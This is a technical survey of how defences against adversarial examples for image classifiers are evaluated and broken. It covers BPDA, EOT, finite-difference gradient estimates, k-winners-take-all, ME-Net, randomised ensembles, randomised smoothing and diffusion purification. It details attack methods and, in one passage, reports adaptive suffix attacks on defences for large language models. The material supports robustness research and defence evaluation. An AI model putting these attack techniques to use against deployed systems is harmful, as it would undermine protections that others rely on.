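*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the BaRT team ran several white-box attacks, including BPDA combined with EOT, but no black-box ones. Black-box attacks might have exposed a bad gradient.

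Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner tested the learned stand-ins directly in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. BaRT's designers helped with details but could not release their code or weights, so the three researchers built their own version. They used Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. Every attack took 40 steps and used EOT. The attacks differed only in the derivative they used for the transformations.

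| Derivative used on the backward pass | Accuracy left with 26 transformations (%) | Accuracy left with the 21 differentiable ones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned networks for most transformations | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity for all transformations | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact derivative where one exists, learned networks elsewhere | 25.2 | Not applicable |
| Exact derivative for all transformations | Not available | 26.1 |

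Accuracy on clean images was about 88 per cent in both cases. The last column isolates the effect of the stand-ins, because an attacker does not need them there. Replacing exact derivatives with learned ones raised the measured accuracy by 39 percentage points on the same defence with the same number of steps. The identity, which required no training, gave a much stronger attack than the learned networks.

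Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. The imitation networks followed the BaRT team's design of six small convolutional layers, so each output pixel could depend only on input pixels within about 11 positions, in images 224 pixels wide. If a transformation crops 40 pixels from every edge and enlarges the rest, the top left corner of the output shows a point 40 rows and 40 columns away in the input, which is too far for any network of this design to reproduce. Training may also have stopped at a poor solution. The networks were trained on ordinary images, but in an attack most of them received images that other transformations had already altered. And because the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all the transformations in the chain, one bad approximation can make the whole gradient inaccurate.

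The re-evaluation shows that the original attack measured robustness poorly, but it does not give a corrected figure for the original BaRT, which had a thousand classes and different weights. The 25 per cent figure is only an upper bound on accuracy under attack, since five of the 26 transformations still had learned stand-ins.

To avoid the approximation problem, Sitawarin and colleagues then built a new defence from differentiable transformations only and tuned its settings for maximum robustness. It kept 70.8 per cent accuracy under ordinary EOT but 6.3 per cent under a stronger attack with a different loss and optimiser. So BPDA had missed part of BaRT's weakness, and noise in the averaged gradients could hide much of the rest. They recommend that such defences use only transformations with exact derivatives, which allow reliable evaluation and provide the good gradients that adversarial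 training also needs.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

The BaRT team had tested their defence with an adaptive attack, and by 2020 this was normal. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time of their study. They wanted to know whether this testing meant that the newer defences were robust.

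For "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020), Tramèr et al. chose thirteen defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and they took only one when two seemed likely to fail in the same way. They report results for every defence they selected, so the outcome does not depend on leaving out defences that held. For each, they explain why they doubted the original evaluation, which attacks failed and which one worked. Earlier papers had usually shown only the final attack, which may have encouraged designers to copy an attack that had broken some other defence.

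All thirteen defences had substantially lower accuracy than their designers had claimed. Most were no more robust than the same model without the defence. The attacks used only known techniques, so Tramèr and colleagues blamed the way designers had applied those techniques. They offered their code or adversarial examples to all the designers before publication, and every group that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

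Above all, they advise starting with the simplest possible attack and adding complexity only when it fails. They also draw out six themes:

1. Attack the whole defence, or a function close to it, and avoid extra terms in the loss.
2. Find the few components that matter and target those.
3. Change the objective if another one is easier to optimise, for instance by choosing a target label.
4. Use a loss for which a higher value always means a stronger attack.
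5. Try different optimisation methods, including some that use no gradients.
6. If the defence includes adversarial training, train it against a strong attack.

The fourth theme explains some failures that neither BPDA nor EOT could have fixed. One defence, *The Odds are Odd*, adds noise to an input and flags it as adversarial if the logits change too much. Its designers attacked it with PGD and EOT combined, so that the adversarial images would tolerate the noise, but had little success. PGD pushes the model towards extreme confidence in the wrong label, which the detector also detects. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for images whose logits matched those of a clean image from another class. The detector caught at most 17 per cent of these, compared with a claimed detection rate of 71.4 per cent, and it caught none when they applied EOT to the new objective.

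The study's broader conclusion, that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, is still disputed. Two of its thirteen cases directly concern gradients that a simple stand-in does not capture.

### k-winners-take-all

The k-winners-take-all defence (k-WTA), whose three designers included Xiao and Zheng, replaces the ReLU function that most networks use between layers. Its rule keeps only the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the others to zero:

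φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, k was a tenth of each layer's size. Suppose a layer has ten neurons, so that only the largest output survives, and the top two values are 2.00 and 1.99. If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 2.01, the first neuron's output drops from 2.00 to zero and the second's jumps from zero to 2.01, so the next layer receives a very different input. With ReLU, the first output would have stayed at 2.00 and the second would have risen only from 1.99 to 2.01.

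Unlike most defences that obfuscate gradients, k-WTA does so by design. The gradient exists and is correct at almost every point, but it holds only until the winners change. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction and found many abrupt jumps, separated by flat stretches, within a 0.1 per cent change to the input. When they ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

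The designers had claimed 13.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinarily trained network, and 50.0 per cent for an adversarially trained one, against attacks that changed pixels by up to 8 brightness levels. They had checked these figures by transferring attacks from an independently trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. According to Tramèr and colleagues, transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50 per cent or lower.

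Although the network is deterministic, the attacker can get around the jumps by adding random noise to the input and averaging over it. The noise takes the place of a defence's own randomness in EOT. Without this averaging, an attacker who follows the gradient can go the wrong way. For example, suppose the loss falls with a slope of −1 along some direction but jumps up by 0.03 every 0.01. The gradient is −1 wherever it exists, but the loss rises by a net 0.02 over each interval of 0.01, which is a slope of about 2 over longer distances.

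Averaging the gradient at many nearby points would not help in this example, because it is −1 at all of them. The attacker has to compare values of the loss across the jumps. Let u be a list of independent Gaussian random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, one for each pixel, and let σ set the size of the noise. The loss averaged over the noise is smooth, even though the original loss is not, and its gradient is

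∇ E[ L(x + σu) ] = E[ u · ( L(x + σu) − L(x − σu) ) ] / (2σ)

This formula contains no derivative of the network. The estimate moves towards u if the loss is higher at x + σu than at x − σu, and away from u otherwise. In the example, noise much wider than 0.01 gives an average close to 2, the slope of the overall trend.

Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 noisy inputs per step, with σ equal to 8 brightness levels, for 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image. Accuracy fell to zero for the k-WTA network with ordinary training and to 0.16 per cent for the one with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone keeps nearly half of the images correct at this perturbation budget, so adding k-WTA removed almost all of the benefit of adversarial training.

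Unlike the formula above, the one printed in their paper averages gradients of the loss at the noisy points. This is probably a slip, because they propose estimating gradients from finite differences, and the printed formula divides by σ, which is needed for a finite-difference estimate but not for an average of gradients. SecML-Torch's tutorial *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, which adapts the attack, also describes it as a finite-difference method.

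The tutorial separates two faults in the original kind of evaluation with a test on only five images. All five survived a standard PGD attack that returned its last step. Two failed when the attack instead kept the best image from any step. When the attack averaged over 300 noisy inputs per step, only one survived.

### ME-Net

ME-Net randomly deletes a large share of an image's pixels, then fills the gaps using matrix estimation. This technique treats the image as a table of numbers and looks for a simple table, made from a few underlying patterns, that agrees with the remaining entries. The designers trained the classifier on many reconstructions of each image, hoping it would rely less on small details. Once trained, the defence draws a single random mask for each input.

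The defence closely resembled total variance minimisation, which BPDA and EOT had already defeated, but its designers had tested it thoroughly and found that it withstood their attacks. Their main white-box attack was PGD with BPDA, using the identity as the stand-in for all of the preprocessing. They dealt with the randomness by restarting the attack several times. They also designed two attacks of their own, but both did considerably worse than the plain BPDA attack.

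Tramèr and colleagues suspected two faults in the attack. Each step used one random mask, so it followed a gradient that applied to that mask and not to the next. Restarting the attack does not help, because each step still uses a single mask. The attack also used BPDA for more of the defence than necessary. Once the mask is known, deleting pixels has an exact derivative, 1 for each pixel kept and 0 for each pixel deleted, so only the reconstruction needed a stand-in.

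They first reproduced the designers' attack on CIFAR-10, which left an ordinarily trained classifier with 35 per cent accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 50 per cent. Averaging the gradient over 40 masks at each step reduced these figures to 15 and 32 per cent. The accuracy of a third version, which used a slower reconstruction method, fell to 13 per cent.

However, a finer use of BPDA, with the exact derivative for the mask and the identity only for the reconstruction, made the attack slightly weaker. This may be because each draw then provides a gradient only for the pixels its mask kept, so each pixel gets fewer samples. The coarser approximation misled the designers mainly because they used it without averaging over draws.

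Tramèr and colleagues also checked whether the preprocessing was close to the identity. One of the two reconstruction methods was not, because it failed to fill in the gaps in these small images and returned roughly the masked image. Approximating it by the identity was still good enough to bring accuracy down to 15 per cent. This counts against the rule proposed by Qiu and colleagues, who regarded a large difference between input and output as essential for stopping BPDA and credited ME-Net with that property.

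The last 15 per cent may reflect real robustness. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier directly, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10 per cent, whereas an ordinary classifier would have fallen to zero. They took this as some support for the designers' idea that training on masked images teaches a network more robust features. The adversarially trained version reached 32 per cent, below the 40 per cent or more that the same network achieves with adversarial training alone, probably because it had trained against the same weak attack its designers used to test it.

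### Spiking networks

ME-Net and BaRT add steps without a derivative in front of a classifier. In a spiking neural network, such steps are part of every neuron. Incoming signals raise a neuron's voltage, which gradually leaks away. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron outputs a spike, counted as 1, and the voltage resets. Otherwise the neuron outputs 0.

As with the threshold neurons that led to the straight-through estimator, researchers train these networks with a stand-in for the threshold's derivative, here called a surrogate gradient. A gradient attack on a spiking network is therefore already a form of BPDA. The evaluator has to choose the surrogate, and its width makes a large difference. One common form is

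slope = 1 / (1 + β|v − θ|)²

where v is the voltage, θ is the threshold and β sets how quickly the slope falls with distance from the threshold. For a neuron whose voltage is 0.4 below the threshold, β = 10 gives a slope of 0.04, while β = 100 gives about 0.0006. The narrower surrogate almost removes this neuron from the gradient, although a moderate change to the image might make it fire. Over several layers and many time steps these factors multiply, and the gradient can vanish in the same way as in a defence that runs a long loop. A very wide surrogate has the opposite fault, since it gives weight to neurons that no permitted change could bring to the threshold.

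The measured robust accuracy of a spiking network can therefore depend on the attack's surrogate as well as on the network. The surrogate that works best for training may not work best for an attack, and the attacker can use a different one. The 2025 paper *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* links smooth stand-ins to added noise. On this view, a wider surrogate corresponds roughly to averaging over more noise, much as a larger σ does in the attack on k-WTA. An evaluator can run the attack with several widths and count an image as robust only if every attack on it fails. The evaluator can also check the result with a finite-difference attack on the loss, which uses no surrogate.

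## Randomised defences and how well averaging measures them, 2018 to 2026

Randomness protects a classifier if no single altered image fools it on most random draws. It can also only add noise to the attacker's gradient, in which case adversarial examples still exist and a longer attack will find them. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator must decide what counts as a correct answer when a defence labels the same image differently on different draws.

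### What robust accuracy means for a random classifier

Let p be the share of random draws on which a defence labels a given altered image correctly, and suppose that p is 0.6.

| How the evaluator scores the image | Chance of a correct result |
|---|---|
| One draw | 0.6 |
| Majority vote over 500 draws | Almost 1 |
| Correct on all of ten separate draws | 0.006 |

Robust accuracy is the average of this score over the test images, after the attacker has altered each one to make its score as low as possible. The attacker's gain depends on the scoring rule. Lowering p from 0.95 to 0.55 reduces the score by 40 percentage points if the defence makes one draw, but by only about one point if it takes a vote over 500 draws.

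Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) describe two alternatives to voting in the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. A defence can average the logits over its draws and pick the class with the highest average, or it can reject any image on which the draws disagree. Averaging and voting can give different answers. If the true class leads by 1 on two draws and trails by 5 on a third, it wins the vote but loses on the average. Designers usually make one draw for defences with few random settings, about 30 draws for random cropping, and 500 or more for the most random defences.

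### Averaging the loss or averaging the prediction

Let pᵣ be the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class on draw r. An untargeted EOT attack usually averages the loss, −log pᵣ, over the draws. The attacker could instead average the probabilities and then take the loss. Because −log is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

E[ −log pᵣ ] ≥ −log E[ pᵣ ]

If pᵣ is 0.9 on half the draws and 0.1 on the other half, the average loss is 1.20, while the loss of the average probability is 0.69.

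The gap matters because a few extreme draws can dominate the average loss. Suppose that, with two classes, one altered image gets a pᵣ of 0.9 on nine draws out of ten and one in a million on the tenth, while another gets 0.3 on every draw. The first has the higher average loss, 1.48 against 1.20, but it fools the classifier on only one draw in ten, while the second fools it every time. The targeted objective of 2017 has the opposite bias, because it penalises draws where the attack fails.

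The attacker should therefore match the objective to the scoring rule:

- If the defence averages its probabilities or logits, the attacker should average them in the same way and then take the loss.
- If it takes a majority vote, the average probability is a reasonable smooth substitute for the share of votes.
- If it makes one draw, the attacker should average a loss over the draws, preferably a bounded one such as 1 − pᵣ, so that no draw can outweigh the rest.
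- If the attacker may submit the same image many times, the best image is still the one with the lowest p.

Stopping at the first misclassification is a mistake under all of these rules except the last, where it still wastes attempts. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, for deterministic models. Its mode for randomised models averages 20 draws per step. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* found AutoAttack weaker than ordinary EOT against a defence that uses random transformations, and recommended maximising the expected loss rather than searching for an image that the model misclassifies once.

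### More steps or more draws

Gao and colleagues asked whether EOT is needed. They measured an attack's computation by the number of gradients it uses, which is the number of steps times the number of draws per step. Against a defence that rotates each image by up to 90 degrees in either direction, an attack with ten steps of five draws each and an attack with fifty steps of one draw each both succeeded on every image.

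They then reran the published attacks on five defences without averaging, adjusting only the number of steps and the step size.

| Defence | Published attack, steps × draws | Success (%) | Steps with one draw each | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 99.0 |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
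| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 100 | 40,000 | 98.4 |
| *The Odds are Odd* | 100 × 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 96.1 |

Gao and colleagues explain that an attack with many small steps already averages over the randomness, because each step uses a new draw. In the earlier example, a pixel's gradient has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. Ten single-draw steps move this pixel an average of 1.6 steps in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 3.1. One step that averages ten draws moves it an average of 0.47 of a step, with a standard deviation of 0.88. The mean is about half the standard deviation in both cases, so ten single-draw steps of roughly a third of the size achieve a similar result with the same computation. This equivalence fails if the gradient changes a lot from one step to the next.

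The pruning result in the table may be affected by the flaw in the 2018 implementation, since Gao and colleagues started from that code. According to the appendix, the 1,000 draws listed for the original attack on k-winners-take-all is a representative figure, and the attack increased its draws from 100 to 20,000 as it ran. The single-draw attack therefore saved more computation than the table suggests.

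EOT helped against heavier noise. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and ran targeted attacks that each used 1,000 gradients. The attack succeeded on 40.3 per cent of images with 100 steps and ten draws per step, compared with 34.8 per cent with 1,000 steps and one draw per step. Averaging can also be faster, because a computer with enough memory can process all the draws for one step in parallel, while the steps must run in sequence.

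The number of draws per step is not very informative unless the evaluator also reports the number of steps and the step size. It is also poor evidence for the claim that a defence is too random to attack, because attacks broke four of these five defences with 4,000 gradients or fewer per image.

### Robustness and invariance

A classifier is invariant to a defence's randomness if it gives an image the same label for every random draw. Designers want this because otherwise the defence mislabels ordinary images. They usually achieve it by training the classifier on randomly transformed images. But if the label never depends on the transformation, the defended classifier behaves exactly like the undefended one. Gao and colleagues concluded that such a defence protects the classifier only to the extent that the classifier has not adapted to it.

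They proved this in a simple setting. Each input is a single number x, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for one class or −1 for the other. The undefended classifier predicts the class from the sign of x. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker may change x by up to 1. Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The last column below, which follows from their formulas, gives the inputs that stay correct as a share of all inputs.

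| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Correct inputs that survive the attack (%) | All inputs correct under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |
| Noise added, classifier not retrained | 71.1 | 70.4 | 50 |
| Noise added, classifier retrained | 76.0 | 65.8 | 50 |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |

As the classifier becomes more invariant, the third column falls from 70.4 back to 59.4. Gao and colleagues' theorem states that this decline is strict when the defender shifts the decision boundary and then adds voting. The last column shows that at this budget the noise never increased the total number of inputs still classified correctly under attack. It caused more errors before the attack, which left fewer correctly classified inputs for the attacker to change. This fits their conclusion that the apparent robustness of such defences results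 from the errors the defences introduce.

The theorem covers only this one-dimensional case, but experiments on Imagenette gave results consistent with it. With up to six of BaRT's transformations, retraining raised clean accuracy above 90 per cent and brought the attack's success rate close to 100 per cent. With strong Gaussian noise, targeted attacks almost never worked before retraining but worked much more often afterwards.

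The pattern may not hold for every dataset. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* reports that its tuned defence failed on Imagenette but added substantial robustness on CIFAR-10, and more when combined with adversarial training.

### Choosing a classifier at random

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) give a theoretical argument that randomness can help in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game and prove that it has no Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, if both sides are deterministic and the attacker is penalised for altering images. The penalty can depend on how many images the attacker alters or on how far it moves them. They also argue that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better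 in the worst case.

Choosing between classifiers at random can help when no single perturbation fools them all. Suppose two classifiers have margins of 0.5 + x and 0.5 − x, where a positive margin means a correct label. The image starts at x = 0 and the attacker may move it by up to 0.6. The attacker can fool the first classifier at x = −0.6 and the second at x = 0.6, but no value of x fools both. A defender who picks one at random for each input therefore keeps 50 per cent accuracy, compared with none when using either classifier alone.

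The same example defeats an attack that averages. The average margin is 0.5 for every x, so its gradient is zero, the attack stays at x = 0 and the evaluator reports 100 per cent accuracy. Moving to x = 0.6 would have given margins of 1.1 and −0.1 and halved the accuracy. More draws can't correct this, because the average over two classifiers is already exact. (A defender who averaged the two margins, instead of picking one, would have a deterministic classifier that no x can fool.)

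With a log loss, a random starting point would make the attack succeed, because the average loss rises on both sides of zero. But a random start does not always help. Suppose the attacker can make two changes, a and b, with a² + b² ≤ 1, and the two classifiers' margins are 0.9 − a and 0.9 − b. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 fools the first classifier, but the average log loss there is only 0.54. The average is highest, at 0.60, when a and b are both about 0.71. Each margin is still 0.19 at that point, so an attack that maximises the average loss perfectly fools neither classifier.

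Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that this can happen in any number of dimensions. When the defence chooses at random among linear two-class classifiers, each step of the averaged attack equals a PGD step against a single auxiliary classifier, whose weights are a weighted sum of the members' weights. That classifier need not belong to the ensemble, so the attack can miss a perturbation that fools one of the members.

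Their alternative, ARC, takes the members one at a time, starting with the one the defence uses most often. For each member, it estimates the nearest decision boundary, adds a step that would cross that boundary to the perturbation found so far, and scales the result to the budget. It keeps the new perturbation only if the true expected accuracy does not rise. When the members are linear two-class classifiers that all label the image correctly, ARC always finds an adversarial perturbation if one exists, though not necessarily the best one.

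Dbouk and Shanbhag then tested Pinot and colleagues' method, which trains a second network on adversarial examples for the first and picks one of the two at random. The L∞ budget below is 8 brightness levels out of 255, or 4 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | One adversarially trained network (%) | Random pair, averaged PGD (%) | Random pair, ARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.55 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
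| CIFAR-10 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ImageNet | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

Pinot and colleagues reported 55 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42 per cent for adversarial training. The gain disappears under ARC, and the best mixture always uses the first network. Adding ten random restarts to the averaged attack raised the measured accuracy from 61.10 to 62.95 per cent, as expected if a higher average loss can mean fewer errors.

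Dbouk and Shanbhag's results do not contradict the theory, which guarantees that a better mixture exists but not that this training method finds it. The theory is also limited, because the 2020 result applies to penalised attackers. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) points this out and studies games in which both sides may randomise.

### Randomised smoothing

Voting over noisy copies can give a guarantee that does not depend on any attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the image. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label for every perturbation with an L2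 norm smaller than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a Gaussian curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. More noise gives a larger radius, as long as f still classifies the noisy images correctly.

The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with the known probabilities. With two classes, this is one whose boundary is flat and lies at right angles to the perturbation δ. Shifting the image by δ lowers the share of noisy copies in class A from p_A to

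Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

and every other classifier loses less. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a perturbation of size 0.3 leaves at least 75 per cent of the copies in class A. The share cannot fall to one half until the size reaches 0.64, which is R. No assumption about f's gradients enters the argument, so a stronger attack cannot overturn it. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is the largest possible if nothing is known about f beyond these probabilities.

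Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the class and another 100,000 to put a lower bound on p_A, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying a radius that is too large. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. For ordinary predictions they used only 100 copies, and the classifier abstained on the 12 per cent of images where the vote was too close. An attacker can force more abstentions with a perturbation just inside the radius.

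The certified radii are small. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified at an L2 radius of 0.5 on 49 per cent of test images, and at a radius of 3 on 12 per cent. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 could change 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness levels each. An L∞ perturbation that changes every value in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image by 8 levels has an L2 norm of about 12, so these certificates do not cover most of the perturbations in the L∞ tests above.

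### Attackers who try again

An attacker who needs only one error can submit the same image repeatedly. If a random classifier labels the image correctly with probability p each time, the chance that it is correct on all N independent attempts is pᴺ. At p = 0.9 and N = 20, that is 12 per cent. The random pair in the example above, with 50 per cent accuracy on one attempt, is correct on all of ten attempts about once in a thousand times.

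Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, compared a randomised defence with a version that fixes its random seed and so makes the same draws every time. The two are equally accurate on average on a first attempt. If the attacker repeats the attempt, the fixed version gives the same answer, while the random one has new chances to fail. For randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, repetition alone pushed the random version's accuracy below that of the fixed version, even when each prediction was a vote over 100 noisy copies.

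If the seed is fixed, an attacker who knows the seed can optimise against those particular draws, and smoothing loses its certificate, which depends on fresh noise. To test how much this matters, Lucas and colleagues ran PGD against the fixed-seed and random versions of three defences. The two versions of smoothing were equally robust with about five or more noisy copies. For a defence that nudges a noisy image towards more probable images, the two versions were almost identical.

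The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 67 per cent with one fixed noise pattern, 83 per cent when it alternated between two, and 88 per cent with three, the same as with random noise. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the robustness comes from the noise removal. But an attacker could average exactly over three known patterns, so the rise from 67 to 88 per cent may mean that the attack worked poorly against even a little randomness, in which case the 88 per cent figure overstates DiffPure's robustness.

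Deterministic defences also allow a check that uses no gradients. Lucas and colleagues ran grid searches over slices of one to six dimensions through the space around each image. For an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found all the vulnerable images that any method had found. For k-winners-take-all, it found 86 per cent of them, while the grid search found 95 per cent. They recommend that anyone who proposes a random defence also test a deterministic version.

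### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies differ over how much averaging is enough. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes EOT as a transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against some random draws and the defence then makes others. It adds that the standard method treats the order of averaging and computing the loss as interchangeable, which Jensen's inequality shows is only an approximation. The paper tested the comparison with transfer attacks by attacking diffusion-based defences under one fixed set of random draws and evaluating the images under another. Accuracy was consistent with published figures, and perturbations made under different draws had a mean correlation of 0.08. This suggests that the published attacks had averaged away little of the randomness. With enough draws, however, EOT approaches the true average and resembles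 a transfer attack less.

Small sample counts remain common. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that a new random defence has 76.10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, at an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels, under an attack with 100 PGD steps, five draws per step and five restarts. Accuracy fell steadily from 79.80 per cent at ten steps, and the defence's designers regard this as a sign of informative gradients. They also ran AutoAttack's random mode, a transfer attack and a gradient-free attack. These are good checks, but the steady fall is weak evidence because an attack on the wrong average can also improve with more steps and then level off. The PGD attack also used 500 gradients per restart, well below what some of the defences in Gao and colleagues' table required.

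Randomness is more clearly useful against black-box attackers, who need another query for every extra draw. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a random factor. Every adversarial example still works if the factor is positive, as with the fixed rescaling of logits in defensive distillation, but an attacker who relies on small changes in the scores sees mostly noise. The paper tests an attack that averages up to ten queries at each of 1,000 iterations. The attack succeeded on almost 80 per cent of images against one earlier random defence and 70 per cent against two others, and the paper reports that random logit scaling cut its success by at least around 45 per cent. A wider range of factors forces the attacker to average more queries. The defence therefore slows the attack without making the classifier more robust, and a white-box attacker could read the logits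 before they are scaled.

The difficulty is greater for text, because an attacker can change it only in whole units. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used an adaptive attack that adds a short suffix to a prompt, and reduced the robustness of most deterministic defences to nearly zero. When the defence randomly masked or replaced parts of the prompt before checking it, the same attack left robustness above 60 per cent. According to the paper, the true figure is probably quite low. It recommends reporting a certified lower bound alongside the result of any attack on a random defence.

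## Purification by generative models and the move to exact gradients, 2020 to 2026

Purification defences pass an input through a generative model to remove a perturbation before classification. In 2018, BPDA reduced the accuracy of one such defence, PixelDefend, to the level of guessing, using the identity function as a stand-in for the purifier. Later purifiers ran their models for hundreds or thousands of steps, and several designers used BPDA with EOT as their strongest test. From 2022, researchers also attacked these defences with gradients taken through the purifier itself, which were approximate at first. Later attacks used exact gradients, meaning the derivatives of the whole defended model for given random draws, and reduced accuracy much further than BPDA had.

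The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 unless otherwise stated.

### Purification with an energy-based model

An energy-based model is a neural network U that assigns each image a single number, its energy. Probable images have low energy:

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

Nobody can compute the constant Z for real images, but Langevin dynamics can draw samples without it. Each step moves the image slightly towards lower energy and adds a little noise:

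xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) ∇U(xₖ) + τzₖ

Here τ sets the step size and zₖ is fresh Gaussian noise.

*Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) used this process to protect an ordinary classifier. The defence starts from the submitted image, takes 1,500 Langevin steps with τ = 0.01, and classifies the result. A long enough run removes all trace of the starting image, including the perturbation, so the defence has to stop while the image still shows the same object. Runs of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness, and the benefit levelled off at about 2,000 steps. Energy models often produce oversaturated images in such long runs, so Hill and colleagues changed the training procedure to keep the images realistic.

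Langevin purification gives a random output, so the defended classifier was defined as the average of its logits over infinitely many runs, approximated with 150. The attack combined EOT with BPDA, treating the whole Langevin run as the identity in the backward pass. It averaged 15 runs per step for 50 steps, with five random restarts. An image misclassified over those 15 runs counted as a success only if it was also misclassified over 150. The defence's accuracy was 84.12 per cent on clean images and 54.90 per cent under attack, which was better than standard adversarial training in the reported comparison.

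Hill and colleagues described BPDA with EOT as the strongest known attack on preprocessing defences. They thought the identity function was a reasonable stand-in for the purifier because a purifier should preserve an image's main features. They also tested the attack's settings and found that its strength levelled off at 20 to 30 draws per step and that most of its successes came within the first 50 steps. As in Xiao and Zheng's evaluation, these checks would not reveal a stand-in whose gradient pointed the wrong way on average.

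### DiffPure

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a defence called DiffPure. It first adds noise to the submitted image x in a single operation:

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in about 100 steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

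On CIFAR-10, DiffPure runs the noising process a tenth of the way to pure noise. With a common noise schedule, √α is about 0.95 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Pixel values in these models usually run from −1 to 1, so this standard deviation is about five times the largest change the attacker may make to a pixel.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. This supports the idea that noise masks the perturbation, but it does not show that the denoiser will recover the right object. Too much noise also hides the object, so accuracy on clean images falls as the noise increases.

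DiffPure treats denoising as a continuous process described by a stochastic differential equation, which a numerical solver solves in small steps. Papers often call this version score-based, because the network estimates the score, the direction in which images become more probable. Another version, DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model), defines the steps directly. The two are closely related, and *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats them as interchangeable.

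### Why backpropagation runs out of memory

Every step of purification runs a neural network, and backpropagation normally stores the network's intermediate values for the backward pass. A hundred denoising steps therefore take about a hundred times the memory of one. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured this for an energy-based purifier on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 Langevin steps, a tenth of the full defence. BPDA with the identity avoids the problem because it differentiates only the classifier.

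Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method instead. For a process described by a differential equation, the gradient follows a second differential equation, which a solver can run backwards from the purified image to the input. The solver reconstructs the intermediate images as it goes, so the attacker does not have to store them.

A numerical solver run backwards does not exactly retrace its forward path. Suppose each forward step lowers a value by a tenth, so 1 becomes 0.9. Running the same rule backwards adds a tenth of the current value, which gives 0.99 instead of 1. After a hundred steps in each direction, the recovered value is about 0.37. This example exaggerates the error, but it shows how an attacker can end up computing derivatives at images the defence never produced.

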